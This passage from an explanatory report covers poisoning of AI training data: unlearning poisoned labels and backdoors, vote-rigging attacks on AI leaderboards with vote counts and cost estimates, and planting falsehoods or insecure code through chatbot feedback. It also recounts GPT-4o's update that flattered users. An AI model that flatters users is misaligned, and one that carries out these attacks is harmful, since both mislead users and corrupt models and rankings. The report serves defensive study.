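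A developer that knows who made each label can delete everything submitted by an account it has identified as an attacker's, without working out which labels were dishonest. This removes all of the account's bad labels, along with some good ones. Labels from the attacker's other accounts would remain unless the vendor could link those accounts to the first.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular training examples from a trained model with a fraction of the computing that retraining needs. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They tested the methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they had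 trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. No method consistently did as well as retraining.

The results depended heavily on the type of attack. In one attack meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, 750 poisoned images, 1.5% of the data, cut it to 81.7%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised accuracy to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, while two other removal methods left the classifier no better than guessing. Continued training generally failed against attacks aimed at a particular image, and none of the methods removed a backdoor that made GPT-2 misjudge reviews containing a trigger word.

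Most unlearning methods did well on the standard check, which tests whether the model still treats the deleted examples as familiar. The researchers then added faint random noise to some training examples, ran the unlearning methods, and found traces of that noise in the model even where the standard check had suggested success.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of ordinary ones, so a method that uses little compute can't move it all the way back. Poisoned examples also move the model in directions that clean examples barely affect, so more training on clean data doesn't reverse the change. The second reason would fit a backdoor in preference data, where honest labels contain no evidence about the trigger.

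More recent results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on flipped labels and backdoors in image classifiers, and found that success varied a lot with the attack and its settings. One method preserved the classifier's accuracy when removing 2,500 flipped labels, but not when removing 5,000. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reverses the training steps for poisoned examples in models that summarise text. This takes 30 to 40 minutes for about 1,000 examples on one graphics processor, with very little drop in quality. However, the method relies on the model's loss differing between poisoned and clean examples.

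These methods also start from a list of the poisoned examples. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate quickly once the developer has identified less than 80% of them. But in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method that weakens the parts of a network most closely tied to the known poisoned examples removed one kind of image backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples were known. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

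RLHF adds a further step to removal, because the poison passes from the reward model to the main model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a method that first reverses the effect of selected labels on the reward model, then adjusts the main model to match. It is meant to correct particular responses with less computation than repeating RLHF. Results for image classifiers and GPT-2 suggest that the effects of an attacker's labels could be harder to remove.

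Deleting poisoned labels protects the next model even if the developer leaves the current one unchanged. In the summarisation study, OpenAI trained every new reward model on all the labels it had collected so far. Under that practice, a poisoned label goes into each new reward model until the developer deletes it. Deleting it before the next training run keeps it out of that model with no extra work.

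## Public votes and user feedback that train models

AI leaderboard votes and chatbot user feedback both combine features of product reviews and contracted annotation. A leaderboard voter compares two AI responses, as an annotator does, but doesn't have to be hired and can watch the public ranking change. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down sees no such effect, but some developers train their models on the clicks. In simulations, attackers could move models up a leaderboard even though the site picked the pairs at random, because they wrote their own prompts and could skip any pair that didn't suit them. User feedback gave attackers a free way to influence a model's training, though they had little success getting the model to state new falsehoods when answering open questions.

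### How a leaderboard ranks models

The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models that the site picks at random, and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear as soon as the visitor votes, and people can vote as often as they like. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, which gives each model a score instead of each response.

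The scores use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Arena's *Introducing Max* gives scores of 1500 and 1495 for two versions of the company's own product. A five-point lead means that voters should prefer the first version in about 50.7% of comparisons, a difference that few users would notice. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order of the top models. An ordinary voter can't pick out and delete other people's votes, but the result shows how narrow the leads are.

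Even a narrow lead can be valuable. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that rankings affect which models people use, companies' publicity and funding, and eventually developers' revenue. A developer that rigged votes for its own model would therefore profit directly, as a seller does from false reviews. Arena has a financial reason to keep the rankings credible. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service passed $100 million in annualised revenue eight months after launch. However, Arena's customers include developers whose models it ranks.

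### Moving a model up the ranking

The site pairs models at random and doesn't tell voters which ones they are comparing, which should make rigging difficult. If 129 models are equally likely to appear, any one of them is in only about one pair in 65. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that simple software could recognise a chosen model's responses more than 95% of the time. Recognition is easier because attackers choose the prompt and can collect samples of each model's writing in advance.

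The researchers then simulated an attacker on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker voted only on pairs in which the software recognised the target model.

| Change in rank | Votes needed | Pairs the attacker had to view |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

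Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as 1,236 votes to raise the fourth-placed model to third and 3,125 to push the third-placed model down to fourth. The last column shows the results of random assignment when people can skip. The attacker still gets the right pairs, but has to view around 60 pairs for every vote.

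New models are probably easier targets. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy updated in April 2026, says the site may show new and leading models more often than others and list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. A few hundred rigged votes would then be a large share of the model's total.

Attackers can also raise their model's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it. If their model is just behind a rival, voting for a third model over that rival lowers the rival's score, which may be enough for the attacker's model to overtake it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this effect so that every vote could help the target model, again on a copy of about 1.7 million votes. With 20,000 rigged votes, a little over 1% of the total, they raised models by about ten places on average, compared with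 four when they voted only on pairs that included the target. Even when the target never appeared in a pair, one model rose by five or six places.

According to their abstract, rigging hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the ten-place gain took 20,000 votes and assumed that the attacker always knew which models were in each pair. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the pairs, the gain for one target fell from about ten places to between four and six. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

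Fleisig and colleagues tested similar attacks on a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. They raised models by as many as 20 places by adding up to 10,000 rigged votes, a tenth of the data. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models just below a group with similar scores were the easiest to raise, because a small increase in score moved them past several others.

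Another of their attacks used no dishonest votes. The researchers found the language in which a model did best against its rivals and added votes on prompts in that language, copying real users' verdicts. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts, for example, raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. A site that screened for insincere votes would not flag these. Annotators who write their own prompts could in principle distort a reward model in the same way, by submitting many honest labels on an unrepresentative set of prompts.

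Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of rigged votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that holds for Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, an attacker would need over 500,000 rigged votes to match the one-tenth share used in their experiment. A leaderboard thus behaves more like an average star rating than like a backdoor, because honest voters keep comparing the same models and their votes offset the rigged ones.

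### What leaderboards can do about it

Huang and colleagues describe the cost of an attack with a simple formula:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + pairs viewed × cost per pair + cost of the recognition software

They estimated that the software would cost $440, nearly the entire cost of an attack on a site with no defences. If the site limited each account to viewing 100 pairs, moving a model from fifth to fourth would take 180 accounts. Those would cost between $378 and $7,200, based on the $2.10 to $40 that one shop charged per account on other platforms. If the site also refused to count repeated prompts, the researchers estimated an extra cost of about $2.20 per pair, or $39,600 for 18,000 pairs. That might still be a small expense for a company whose revenue depends on its ranking.

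Defences that look at the votes themselves have had mixed results:

- Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with those an ordinary user would probably cast. This caught naive attackers but missed better-informed ones, unless the site added random noise to its published scores. More noise made attackers easier to detect, but also made the ranking less accurate.
- Min, Pang and colleagues discarded votes for any model that the existing scores gave less than a 30% chance of winning. Their attacks still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. Such a filter would also throw out honest votes for a model that had done unexpectedly well.
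- Fleisig and colleagues suggest verified logins, limits on viewing pairs without voting, and giving each group of similar prompts equal weight. They also tested a different way of weighting the votes, against an attack in which a developer gets copies of other models listed. This cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) instead calculates how many false votes a claim about the ranking can withstand. If one model has 100 more wins than losses against another, 99 forged votes would still leave it ahead. Flipping an existing vote changes the difference by two, so the lead would survive only 49 flips. The method shows which leads are too small to rely on, though it doesn't identify rigged votes.

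A leaderboard can also take away the attacker's choice of prompt. On TTS Arena, which ranks speech generators, a vote affects the public ranking only if the prompt came unchanged from the site's own random pool. Voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old and can't skip a pair. Much the same conditions make random assignment effective in annotation. But the ranking then reflects the organisers' prompts instead of what people want to ask.

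Arena has responded to some of this research. Huang and colleagues reported the weakness in August 2024 and worked with the site's developers on their paper. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for spotting malicious users, and was adding logins and further checks. In a note in the paper, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because the site would be least likely to know about attempts that worked. None of the three research teams tried to change a model's rank on the live leaderboard, so nobody has measured how well its defences work.

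Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, updated in 2026, now explicitly prohibits second accounts, automated access, bad-faith or excessive votes, and paying or accepting money for votes. Amazon's rules also prohibit paid reviews, so much depends on enforcement. Outsiders can help with enforcement, which gives Arena an advantage over a company that buys annotation. Arena has published large sets of votes, and the file that *Certified Corruption Budgets* used includes the time of each vote and a scrambled identifier for each voter, so anyone can search it for suspicious patterns.

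### When leaderboard votes become training data

A rigged vote that only affects a ranking may mislead people about which model is best, but it doesn't change any model. Once developers get the data, rigged votes can affect the models too. Arena says it shares conversation data from its tests of unreleased models with their developers to help improve those models. Its terms of use also let AI providers use visitors' prompts and the resulting responses to develop their products. The 100,000 votes that Fleisig and colleagues studied are public under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including to train a reward model.

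A developer that trains on such votes uses preference labels from people it has never vetted, on prompts those people chose. Votes cast to promote one company's model would train a reward model to give higher scores to that model's way of writing. The attacker probably wouldn't care about this side effect, and might dislike it if it made a competitor's next model more like its own. Someone who wanted to influence training could do so by casting the same votes, without passing an interview or a background check.

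Arena also uses its votes in a product called Max, the system with the scores of 1500 and 1495. Max sends each prompt to the model predicted to handle it best, and the company says that more than five million votes power the system. False votes about one subject might therefore change which model answers users' questions on that subject. The models would stay the same, and Arena could correct the problem by removing the false votes and updating Max.

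### Ratings from chatbot users

When a developer trains a model on chatbot users' ratings, those users can influence the training data even more easily. They need only an ordinary account, and they choose the prompt. They usually rate a response that nobody else will see, so other raters can't outvote them. Like contracted annotators, they can't see the effect of a rating until the developer releases a new model.

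*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a malicious user could do with this access. The attacker could write prompts and rate responses but not write the responses, so they used prompts that sometimes led the model to produce a false statement, and gave the statement a thumbs-up when it appeared. The training method, KTO, uses single responses marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. It makes the good responses more likely and the bad ones less likely.

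The researchers first measured the most that such training could achieve by putting false records directly into the training data, which users can't do. Of the 2,000 records, 200 described animals that don't exist. The trained model then chose the false description in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. These results show that training on ratings can teach a model new "facts", but not that a user can do so.

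An attacker with only a user's access did less well. With the same number of poisoned examples, the model chose the false description on 51% or 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5%. But when the researchers simply asked what the animal was, the model answered as it had before training. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false claim. Multiple-choice questions are a much easier test for the attacker because they show the model the false statement.

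The attack did better with behaviour the model could already produce. After 200 poisoned examples that favoured an insecure way of connecting to a website, 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended programming tasks contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between behaviours it already has is easier than giving it a new belief. This fits the results of Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose attacks always succeeded when the model already mentioned the target in the intended tone fairly often.

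The study also held the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding honest data, a test that seems to be missing for pairwise preference labels. With 100 poisoned examples about false financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, as in pretraining, where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. But the ordinary examples came from UltraFeedback, a general dataset, so few of them probably contradicted the false headlines. Real users who asked about the same news might rate the false answer poorly.

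The results also call for caution because the models had only 7 billion parameters, the ordinary feedback was simulated, and no filter removed suspicious ratings before training. With DPO instead of KTO, the reported effect was far smaller, at 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, although the paper calls the two methods comparable. The researchers also tried their prompting method on GPT-5, a much stronger model, which produced the false statement 43% of the time. This shows that an attacker can get a stronger model to write a false statement to upvote, but not that training on the upvotes would change the model.

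If the number of ratings is what matters, one person might be able to submit 200 thumbs-ups in a day or two. A developer could make this much harder by limiting how many ratings it uses from each account, or by using ratings only to find problems for annotators to examine. Commercial developers may already do so.

### The GPT-4o update

User feedback has already helped make a deployed model worse, without any attacker. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. The model praised poor ideas and, by OpenAI's account, also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

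In a longer account published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure as an example of the risks of learning from user feedback.

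A simple example shows how adding a second reward can have this effect. Suppose the main reward model scores a candid response 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the model trained on users' ratings scores the flattering response 1.0 higher. If the developer adds the second score with a weight of w, the candid response leads by:

0.4 − w

At a weight of 0.3, the candid response is still ahead by 0.1, but at 0.5 the flattering one is ahead by 0.1, and training will push the model towards flattery. This can happen even if every user rated honestly. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't help, because the users' errors are all in the same direction, as an attacker's labels are.

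OpenAI's checks also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update before its general release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. It found out quickly once millions of people were using the model, because the change affected all sorts of conversations. Users would not report a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, because they would not see its effects.

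OpenAI said in May that it would treat flattery and similar problems as reasons to block a release. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was trying to measure whether ChatGPT helps people in the long term, as well as whether they like an answer at the time. The OpenAI contractors whose instructions Cox described in 2026 also aimed to reduce flattery. Paid annotators can thus act as a check on what users reward, if their own labels are honest.

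### The four systems compared

The table sets these two systems beside product reviews and contracted annotation. It describes typical cases, and individual sites and projects differ.

| | Product reviews | Leaderboard votes | Chatbot user feedback | Contracted annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Getting access** | Free account, sometimes a purchase | Open to anyone, with limits on bots and extra accounts | Ordinary user account | Job, contract and identity checks |
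| **Reaching the right item** | Attacker picks the product | Attacker writes the prompt; site picks the models at random | Attacker writes the prompt; model writes the response | Software often assigns items, but some annotators write their own |
| **Seeing the effect** | On the product's page | On the public ranking | Only by testing a later model | Only by testing a later model, often without knowing whose |
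| **Being paid** | Sellers profit from extra sales | Developers profit from a higher rank | Few attackers could turn the effect into money | Few outsiders could profit, but annotators earn wages |
| **Reach of one false entry** | Mainly one product's score | All models' scores, slightly; a model's responses if a developer trains on the vote | Potentially any response from the trained model | Potentially any response from the trained model |
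| **Clean-up** | Delete it and recalculate | Delete it and recalculate, unless a model has trained on it | Delete it and retrain, or return to an earlier model | Delete it and retrain, or return to an earlier model |
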